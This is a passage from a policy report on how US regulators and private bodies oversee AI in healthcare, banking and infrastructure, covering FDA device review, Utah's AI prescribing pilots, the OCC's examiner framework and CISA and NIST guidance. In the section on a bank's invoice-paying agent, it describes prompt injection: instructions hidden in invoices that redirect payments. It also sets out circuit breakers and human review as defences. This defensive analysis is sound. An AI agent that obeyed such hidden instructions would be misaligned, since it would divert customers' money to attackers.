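The FDA reviews the finished device and has no process for approving the general-purpose model inside it. As a compromise, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) suggests a master file, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could rely on in their applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file would be a natural place for the federal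 institute's test results, such as which version of the model it tested and how easily testers could manipulate the model. The developer already receives these findings, so it could include them without waiting for the institute to publish.

None of this is policy yet, but the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and exclude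 software that isn't legally a device.

The same article describes two generative products that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. In 2026, both received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which gives a maker more contact with reviewers but does not allow it to sell the device. Doctors and patients can also ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions. The FDA has reviewed none of the chatbots whose developers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment.

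### Utah's prescribing pilot

States license the people who practise medicine, and Utah is using that power to try out AI that does part of a doctor's job. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by its app. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, checks their medical history and picks one of eight creams and gels. Utah has agreed to go one year without enforcing its rule that only a licensed clinician may prescribe. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that supervision of the app loosens in stages.

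| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after the app has sent it |
| From the 501st | A sample of at least 10%, once a month |

To move up a stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients it should refer to a physician because the medicine is unsuitable for them (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

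The design is sensible because the first-stage review protects patients while producing the evidence for the second stage, and the harm from a wrong acne cream is usually small. But 100 patients is a small sample. If 5% of applicants have a hard stop, the first stage would include about five such patients, and an app that misses 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 500 patients, about 25 of them with a hard stop, an app that misses about 11% would have the same chance of catching them all.

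Agreement with physicians is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because reviewers who see the app's choice first may accept a treatment they would not have chosen themselves. The final stage can miss rare errors for a long time. If the app wrote 200 prescriptions in a month and two were wrong, a check of 20 would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

Nolla must report harm to patients within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm or implying that the state endorses its product. It also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors vetted by the office.

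These terms came after a dispute over an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The head of the state's medical licensing board said its members learned of that pilot from the news, and in March 2026 eleven of them asked the state to stop it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the only publication about Doctronic's technology at the time was a company study in which its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 consultations. The study measured diagnosis, not whether the AI can renew prescriptions safely. For the acne pilot, Nolla met the board first, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

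Utah's agreement does not affect federal law. Nolla's app analyses images and deals directly with patients, so the FDA's exemption for advice to clinicians does not seem to cover it. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

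Utah is now drafting a permanent law. The November 24 text distinguishes AI that assists a clinician, AI that acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews its work, and AI that treats patients without meaningful review. Under the test for meaningful review, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The acne pilot would pass only in its first stage. The letter-drafting tool would pass if doctors read each draft, but the hospital group found that premise the hardest to support.

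### What health agencies take from NIST

NIST has helped the FDA most where it could supply a known correct answer. In 2013 the FDA cleared the first of a new generation of DNA sequencers, relying partly on a comparison with a reference human genome that the two agencies had developed. Every maker could test against the same genome, but no comparable reference exists for discharge letters.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also refers device makers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and encryption standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has had some influence on the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent. A 2024 rule required developers of certified health record systems to assess the predictive tools they supplied for validity, reliability, safety, fairness and other qualities much like those in NIST's framework. In December 2025 the department proposed removing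 much of what the rule required on AI.

The federal institute's links with health are mostly about biological weapons. The National Institutes of Health joined the institute's TRAINS Taskforce in 2024, but the FDA was not among the founding members. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that the FDA help set up places to test AI in practice, with support from the institute. Utah's pilots are similar to this proposal but operate under state law. The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device, so it has had little occasion to use the institute's language model results in its decisions.

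### Private assurance bodies

Hospitals have turned to private organisations for some of the help that regulators don't provide. The best known is the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. It publishes a model card, a form on which a supplier states a tool's intended use, training data, test results and known limits. The form makes products easier to compare, but a hospital still has to check the answers because they come from the supplier.

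The coalition also planned a network of laboratories to test health AI. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies in the coalition could influence the testing of their smaller competitors. The concern was reasonable, though the companies and hospitals with a stake in the results also have most of the data and expertise the laboratories need.

In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on using AI. It recommends that hospitals test tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but Medicare accepts the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. If the commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to do it, even for software that the FDA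 does not review.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry that compares the output of AI tools with radiologists' final reports at many sites. Pooling these data helps with rare conditions. If a stroke detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% after an update, reviewers would need about 85 strokes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A hospital that sees ten strokes a month would need more than eight months to reach that number, while ten such hospitals together would need less than one. But if the drop came from a new scanner at a single hospital, the pooled figure would hardly change, and that hospital would have to find the problem in its own records.

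## Finance: AI under bank supervision

Unlike a medical device maker, a bank answers to its regulator mostly after it has started using an AI system. Banks have had federal guidance on checking their own models since 2011, which gave them a head start on hospitals. But when regulators rewrote that guidance in April 2026, they left out generative AI, which is mostly what the federal institute tests.

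### How examiners work

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve examines bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines most other state-chartered banks. States also examine the banks they charter.

The law requires the OCC to examine each bank on site, generally every 12 months, or every 18 months for some small banks with plenty of capital, according to Wellman's *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks* (2025). If examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that the bank must correct it. If the bank doesn't, it risks an enforcement order.

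Much of this depends on the examiner's judgement. In a speech, the OCC (2024) listed the skills the job requires, including fluency with numbers and "a nose for b.s." It also said examiners deserved part of the credit for how well banks coped in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, because examiners had spent years pressing banks to improve their technology. The OCC was judging its own work, but repeated visits give a bank a reason to fix things before they fail.

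Examiners' findings are confidential, so if a supplier's chatbot misquotes interest rates at one bank, the supplier's other customers may never hear of it. The agency, however, examines many banks and can notice when several have the same problem.

### How banks check a model

Model risk management is how banks validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, divides validation into three parts.

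Conceptual soundness concerns the design of the model, including its assumptions and the data behind it. Suppose a bank builds a model of loan defaults using only loans from years of low unemployment. The model may do well on every test the bank can run with those loans and still fail in a recession. A reviewer who asks where the data came from can spot this gap in the data before the model is in use.

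Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. Suppose 380 borrowers default. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so 80 extra defaults would be far too many to attribute to chance. In practice defaults are not independent, because one factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once. The bank would have to find out whether the model was wrong or the economy had changed.

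The bank also can't use this kind of analysis to count the good loans it refused, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

The third part is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank keeps checking whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. The hospital group has to do much the same with its letters.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find flaws, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved would lack independence, and a junior employee whom nobody listens to would lack standing. An assurance case also needs challengers who can find its flaws and get them fixed.

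### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

Bankers call the two documents SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letters that introduced them. The OCC issued the new text the same day in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (April 4, 2011) | SR 26-2 (April 17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Federal Reserve and OCC; the FDIC adopted it in 2017 | All three together |
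| Size of bank | No asset threshold in the original text | Expected to be most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet sums and rule-based software are out |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| AI | Not mentioned, so the general principles applied | Covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
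| Departing from it | Examiners could criticise a bank for it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The great majority of American banks fall below the $30 billion threshold, but they hold less than half of the industry's assets. The agencies say the guidance may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual lines of business.

The new guidance is non-binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore can't object merely because a bank skipped a validation, and must show that skipping it was unsafe or led to a violation of law.

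Regulators have narrowed their definition of model risk in a way that could affect customers. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, and in 2026 as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending model that turns away good borrowers harms them more than the bank. Fair-lending law still applies, but model risk managers now have less reason to look for such mistakes.

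The agencies say in a footnote that they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's general risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC meanwhile withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

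The guidance does not cover the generative models that the federal institute tests. For the models it does cover, the agencies accept that "internal or outside parties" may validate a supplier's model, and that comparing a model with others can be more practical than examining its theory. The institute's results would be naturally suited to both purposes if the guidance covered generative models.

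### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), and an accompanying framework for its examiners. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance covers other models. The agency wrote the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

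The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
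| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC uses "assurance" to mean evidence about the controls, which is narrower than its meaning in the hospital's case. A bank could show that every control on a loan chatbot works and still not know whether the chatbot gives customers good answers. Evidence about the quality of its answers would come under other components, such as performance monitoring.

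Under the first pillar, the OCC suggests that banks state a system's limits "in terms that can be tested", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). "May read balances and book appointments, but may not waive a fee" would qualify because someone can ask the system to waive a fee and see what it does, whereas "Helps customers with their accounts" would be too vague to test. The OCC adds that a bank may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable.

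The language is permissive throughout, describing what banks "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a chatbot that quotes the wrong fee is a compliance problem, just as a clerk's mistake would be.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks ordinary validation, done at one point in time, may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt or a supplier's update changes how the system behaves. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists some tests the OCC mentions, including simulated attacks, subjective assessment by people, and having one language model judge another's output. The appropriate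 amount and frequency of testing, and who should do it, depend on how much is at stake. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC wants monitoring to cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance.

Most banks buy their AI, often from a software company that has built its product on another company's model. The bank may have no contract with the model's developer and may not know which model it is using, but the OCC still holds the bank responsible for its use of the system. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists what the OCC encourages banks to consider: how much of the bank's systems a supplier's AI agents can access, whether the bank can see what they do, who pays for errors, whether the supplier must announce changes to the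 model, and whether the bank may test the system or switch it off. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that a supplier may also add AI to an existing product through an update, with no matching change in the bank's contract.

A community bank that buys most of its software from one supplier probably has no more bargaining power than a small rural hospital, so it would gain the most from a public evaluation that someone else paid for.

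**Independent challenge.** The OCC suggests more frequent or more thorough audit and challenge for systems that are consequential, change fast or act with a lot of autonomy. Challenging another company's language model is harder than challenging a credit-scoring model, because the bank's experts can't inspect the language model's training data. A second language model can serve as an inexpensive challenger, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first, especially if the same company trained both.

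In the framework's executive summary, the OCC refers examiners to the April guidance and to the president's executive order on "super intelligence", but does not mention NIST or federal evaluations of models. A bank could still put a federal evaluation result in its file on a supplier, where an examiner could read it, but the bank would have to explain why the result matters for its own use of the model.

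### Four tiers of risk

The OCC's framework ends with an illustrative method for examiners to sort AI uses by risk. It considers seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes the method's four risk tiers.

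| Tier | Typical profile | OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, wholly or partly on its own; hard to reverse; large effect on money or customers | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2. High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
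| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
| 4. Low | No customer or financial data; takes no action; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from staff |

The OCC provides no formula for combining the factors and no fixed controls for each tier. Its main principle is that a system's consequences matter more than its sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

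One of the factors, explainability, is backed by binding law. A lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant the specific reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's test of explainability is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies such duties. A language model will readily write a plausible reason for a refusal, which is not enough because the applicant is entitled to the actual reason.

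### Three systems at one bank

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses AI to help draft credit memos, to pick out suspicious card payments and to pay invoices for business customers.

The drafting assistant summarises a company's accounts for the loan officer who writes the memo. It runs on a general-purpose model, and the officer has to approve the text, so it matches the OCC's example for Tier 3. It would be in Tier 4 if it only polished internal emails without customer data, and in Tier 2 if it wrote to borrowers by itself. The model could be the same in all three cases, so the bank cannot determine the tier by evaluating the model.

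A public score on long documents would help the bank, like the hospital group, decide which assistants to try, but the bank would then need its own test. It could have experienced officers list every debt and guarantee in 200 old loan files, then count how many the assistant leaves out. Missing one $5 million guarantee in a footnote to the accounts could make a weak borrower look safe. The bank would also have to check how often its officers notice these omissions.

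The fraud model is a different sort of AI. The bank trained it on its own card payments to produce a score rather than text. Suppose it ranks 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and staff have time to check the top 400. If 80 of the frauds are among those 400, the other 20 get through.

The tier depends on how the bank uses the score. A model that only ranks payments for staff would probably belong in Tier 2 or 3, depending on how closely staff follow its ranking. If it could release held payments without human approval, it would match one of the OCC's examples for Tier 1.

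This system isn't built on a general-purpose model, so there is no federal evaluation of an underlying model, and the bank has little need for one. The April guidance covers this kind of system, and outcomes analysis works fairly well because customers soon complain about payments they didn't make. If fraudsters change their methods and only 60 frauds a day reach the top 400, the number that get through doubles to 40, and the bank should notice from the complaints within weeks.

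If the bank replaced the scoring model with a language model that reads each customer's payment history and explains why it flags a payment as suspicious, the system would fall outside the April guidance, even though the task, the staff and the possible losses would stay the same. There might be a federal evaluation of the new model, but it would probably cover subjects such as hacking and science questions, and would be little help in judging how well the model spots stolen cards. The bank's old method of counting the frauds in the top 400 would still be the best test of the new system.

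The payment agent reads invoices and pays them, which puts it in Tier 1. An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. A federal evaluation could help here, because the institute's testers have experience with such attacks and the bank would struggle to produce the same evidence by itself. Suppose the testers found that hidden instructions worked in 5% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 50 invoices would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

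With a result like that, the bank should design the system assuming that someone will eventually hijack the agent. The OCC mentions controls such as narrow permissions, limits on the rate of transactions, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically. If the bank's breaker blocks any payment that would take the day's total to new payees above $50,000, an attacker can divert at most $50,000 a day to new accounts, whichever model the agent runs on. The bank has to test the breaker itself because the federal testers never see it.

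The bank might also have employees approve the payments. If the agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and two employees each spend six hours reviewing them, they have about 22 seconds for each payment. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Yet human oversight helps determine the tier, so a bank could make the agent look less risky on paper by hiring two people who approve payments without really checking them. An examiner could test the reviews by adding a few false invoices to the queue, or by asking how many payments the reviewers rejected last month.

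Results on attacks would be useful only if the bank could get them. While the institute's public reports are paused, the bank would have to ask the developer for them, and ask again after each update.

### Treasury's version of NIST's framework

NIST's work has reached banks most directly through the Treasury Department, which has adapted the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework for financial institutions. *Banking's AI Rulebook*, from FTI Consulting, describes the result, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, as a shared vocabulary and a common set of controls for uses ranging from fraud detection to internal productivity tools. The framework is meant for institutions of all sizes and works much like what NIST calls a profile, though Treasury published it.

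FTI Consulting points out that the framework assumes banks already know where they use AI. Many may not, because suppliers can easily add it in a software update. The first job is therefore to make an inventory, which is tedious because someone has to ask every supplier what AI its products contain and ask again when the products change.

The NIST framework gives banks a method of organising their work but no measurements. A bank could follow the whole framework without seeing any federal test results.

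### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were already looking at banks' use of AI before the November framework. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that regulators were scrutinizing AI in routine examinations. It quoted Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying in May that banks were relying on "existing risk-management frameworks" for AI. By October, all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls, according to a Reuters report cited by Crowell & Moring.

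State regulators have also addressed AI. In May, New York's financial regulator advised that secure programming may require extra testing and human review of AI-written code before it is used. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, issued its own framework for examining AI. The FDIC asked for public comment on its technology examinations in late November, so its approach may still change.

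A bank with a state charter and several lines of business may face similar questions from two or three regulators. This takes time, but the questions are easy to ask and can reveal important facts, for example that a bank doesn't know which of its suppliers' products contain a language model.

### Flexibility and its price

The case for leaving generative AI out of the April guidance is that the old approach suited it poorly. SR 11-7 dates from a time when a bank's model was typically a set of equations that gave the same answer every time. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for making room for responsible innovation. A detailed rule for language models written in 2023 would also be badly out of date by now, while the OCC can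 revise its framework for examiners at any time.

The same piece also argues against removing an ill-fitting framework without replacing it, because examiners would keep asking questions and banks would have to guess which answers were good enough. Banks supervised by the OCC were in this position from April until November. Since then, they have been able to use the framework to anticipate the likely questions, but not to determine which answers will satisfy an examiner.

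A month after the exclusion, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, said that many core principles of model risk management were still a good starting point for generative AI. In the meantime, a large bank with an experienced validation team could carry on much as before. The gap was probably more serious for banks without such a team, and the $30 billion focus gives them less reason to build one.

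The limits on examiners may matter more than the exclusion. Since November 2, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. The OCC has also proposed separating "substantive" violations from "technical" ones, according to Independent Banker's *OCC announces additional updates focusing on material risks*. Wellman reports that, for community banks, the OCC has dropped some checks its policy required at fixed intervals, including a fair-lending risk assessment in every examination cycle.

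An examiner may think the 22-second reviews of the payment agent's work are worthless, but no law sets a minimum review time. The breaker limits the money that can be diverted to new accounts to $50,000 a day. That is about a millionth of the bank's assets, so the financial risk may not count as material, even though $50,000 could be a year's profit for a small business that banks there. The examiner could raise the concern with management but might be unable to require a change.

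Supporters of the limits would answer that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork and too little on what makes banks fail. The criteria still allow action before a loss occurs. The OCC can also act against a large bank for practices it would tolerate at a small one, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Some failures break existing law regardless of what the examiner thinks of the controls. If an agent takes money from a consumer's account without authority, federal rules on electronic transfers determine who bears the loss, though Crowell & Moring expects disputes over what counts as authority when the customer has given an AI agent access to the account.

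Calling a document guidance does not settle how much force it has. The Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule that the agencies should have sent to Congress, according to American Banker. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the OCC's regulations now forbid examiners to issue a matter requiring attention merely because a bank departed from guidance, but examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Law firms are already advising banks to study the November framework closely, so it could become a requirement in practice, as lawyers expected of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. Small banks may then spend money on documents that the OCC did not request, and larger banks may learn at their next examination which of the sixteen components matter to examiners.

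## Infrastructure: AI in power, water and transport

AI mistakes in infrastructure can cause harm that can't be reversed, such as illness from contaminated water, whereas a bank can usually refund a payment that its AI agent sent to the wrong account. Power, water and transport companies rely on operational technology, the computers that control their equipment. Federal regulators have strong powers over some of these companies and hardly any over others. But engineers have long kept dangerous machines safe without fully trusting the software that runs them, and much of what they have learned applies to AI.

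### When software moves equipment

Much of the equipment is old. A utility may keep the same pump controller for 20 years, and older machines often lack the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies from six other countries, lists these limits among the obstacles to adding AI to a plant.

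An AI system must also respond quickly enough for its task. If a tree falls on a high-voltage line, an automatic switch has to cut the power within about a tenth of a second. A model in a distant data centre that takes two seconds to respond would be about 20 times too slow for this, though fast enough to schedule pumps.

Plant engineers also want a control system to respond the same way to the same situation, because otherwise they can't rely on earlier tests. Language models usually don't, because their developers build in some randomness. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a warning from Energy Department researchers that general-purpose models can give varying outputs in energy applications unless users take precautions. An operator can often switch off the randomness, but rewording the question slightly may still change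 the answer.

Failures can also spread from one utility to the next. On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio power company, and operators didn't notice they were losing transmission lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and water pumps stopped in Cleveland and Detroit. The software contained no AI, but an AI monitor that failed silently could have the same effect. Small faults can still have wide effects. The transportation secretary told a Senate hearing on December 2, 2026 that a badly configured router had caused a recent nationwide halt to airline traffic, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

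### Who can give orders

Two years after the blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid compulsory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves them, can impose fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. State commissions oversee most of the local lines that bring power to homes.

Several of these standards affect AI without mentioning it. The cybersecurity standards cover a computer if its failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. That would include a computer running a model that opens circuit breakers, but probably not one that forecasts tomorrow's demand, although a bad forecast can leave a region short of power. Other standards require operators to keep the grid within set limits, whether a person or a model chose the settings. Certified human operators must also staff the control rooms, so a grid company can't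 leave an AI agent to run one alone. An operator could still accept the agent's advice without thinking, though.

Water companies face much weaker rules on their computers. Federal law limits contaminants in drinking water, and the limits are the same whether a person or a model controls the treatment. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their equipment and computers every five years, but they only have to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. Most American systems are too small to be covered. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

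In transport, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, while carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so aircraft makers rely on duplicate systems and on software they can trace to written requirements. Nobody can trace a neural network this way, which helps keep AI out of the most critical controls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration mostly acts after cars are sold, through investigations and recalls. In 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 672 driverless cars after one of them hit a utility pole. Acting after sale lets AI onto the road sooner but exposes the public to undiscovered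 faults.

CISA mainly advises. Its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so a private utility can ignore them. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA was preparing a directive in response to advances in AI. It would have agencies rank software flaws by risk instead of installing every patch as fast as possible. CISA was also rebuilding its workforce after deep cuts and expected to make about 180 job offers that month towards filling 329 posts it considered essential. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that its acting director wants to draw up joint action plans with infrastructure companies, aimed more at quick recovery than at preventing every attack.

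No mandatory grid standard or federal drinking water rule appears to set requirements specifically for AI. This matters little where a rule demands a result, such as not overloading a power line, but more where it prescribes a process. For example, the grid's security standards require companies to authorise and record software changes on the systems they cover, which is awkward to do when a model keeps learning from new data.

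### CISA's advice for plants

CISA's joint guidance from December 2025 is voluntary, and much of it would apply to any new machine. Under the guidance, plant operators should first consider whether simpler technology would do the job, then test the AI away from the live equipment, and always keep a way to run the plant without it.

The guidance uses the Purdue Model to sort a company's computers into levels. Levels 0 to 3 run from sensors and valves up to the systems that supervise a whole site, while levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Small predictive models typically work at the lower levels, for instance to spot early signs of a pump fault, and language models typically at the upper levels, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

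The federal institute mostly tests language models, so its results could support few safety claims by a utility that follows this advice. The results are more relevant to the utility's business networks, where problems can still affect the plant. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut its main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days as a precaution.

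CISA describes an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The last target is hard to meet because failures are rare, as diseases are in screening. Suppose ten of the company's 100 generators fail each year. If the AI predicts nine of these failures and raises one false alarm per generator every two years, staff will get 59 alarms a year, and only about one in seven will be real. Staff may soon start to ignore the alarms.

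CISA is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. It recommends keeping a person in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It also prefers designs that send data from the plant to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant. Some new devices come with AI built in, so buyers should insist on knowing what it does and being able to turn it off.

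The guidance warns that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit ordinary business computing. NIST is revising its own guide to protecting operational technology. The draft adds material on water systems and freight rail, but the September announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), does not list AI among the main changes.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST also plans a profile that would adapt its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure, and its Information Technology Laboratory published a concept note for it on April 7, 2026. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to guide operators towards suitable practices and help them explain their needs to developers and suppliers. For example, a water company could ask for pumps that return to a preset schedule within ten seconds when the AI stops responding. Both sides can test whether a product does this,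 whereas a supplier can agree to provide "reliable AI" without committing itself to anything.

The note gives eight examples of AI systems and features that could make them more trustworthy.

| Example | Features |
|---|---|
| Agents that respond to cyberattacks | Tested and verified guardrails |
| Plant monitoring | Resistance to manipulated input; checks for conditions outside the verified range |
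| Diagnostic assistants | Predictable behaviour, a list of AI components, traceable reasons for each recommendation |
| Systems that combine physics, neural networks and logical rules to keep a network stable | Performance guarantees that others can verify |
| Robots and vehicles | Several kinds of sensor, duplicate safety systems, predictable fail-safe controllers |
| Digital twins of data centres | Planning that keeps the centres running in an emergency without overloading local utilities |
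| Optimisation systems | Gradual, visible loss of performance in bad conditions, with alerts to supervisors |
| Compliance and risk monitoring | Clear explanations and human oversight |

The plant monitor needs a verified region of validity, the range of conditions in which someone has evidence that the system works. If engineers tested a water-demand model at temperatures up to 35°C, a day at 41°C is outside that region. The model may still produce a forecast that looks as certain as any other, so the plant needs a separate check on the temperature.

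The note recommends graceful degradation for optimisation systems, meaning that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. For example, a pump scheduler that loses its weather forecast could use last week's demand, spend a little more on electricity and alert the operator.

Fail-safe operation means that a failure leaves the equipment in a harmless state. A railway signal turns red, for example, if the circuit that detects trains breaks. This is harder to arrange on the power grid, where switching everything off would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. The profile will therefore probably have to define "safe" separately for each sector.

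The concept note gives no date for a draft profile, and NIST appears not to have published one by early December. On its *Concept Note* page, which has not changed since April 7, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and discuss the profile with its staff.

### A pump scheduler inside fixed limits

Suppose a town's water company stores water in a tank that holds 4,000 cubic metres. The pumps that fill it use half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre, and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour by day and 8 cents at night. The company saves 6 cents on each cubic metre it pumps at night instead of by day. It buys an AI scheduler that predicts demand and sets the pumping times. If the scheduler moves 900 cubic metres of pumping a day to the night, the company saves $54 a day, or about $20,000 a year.

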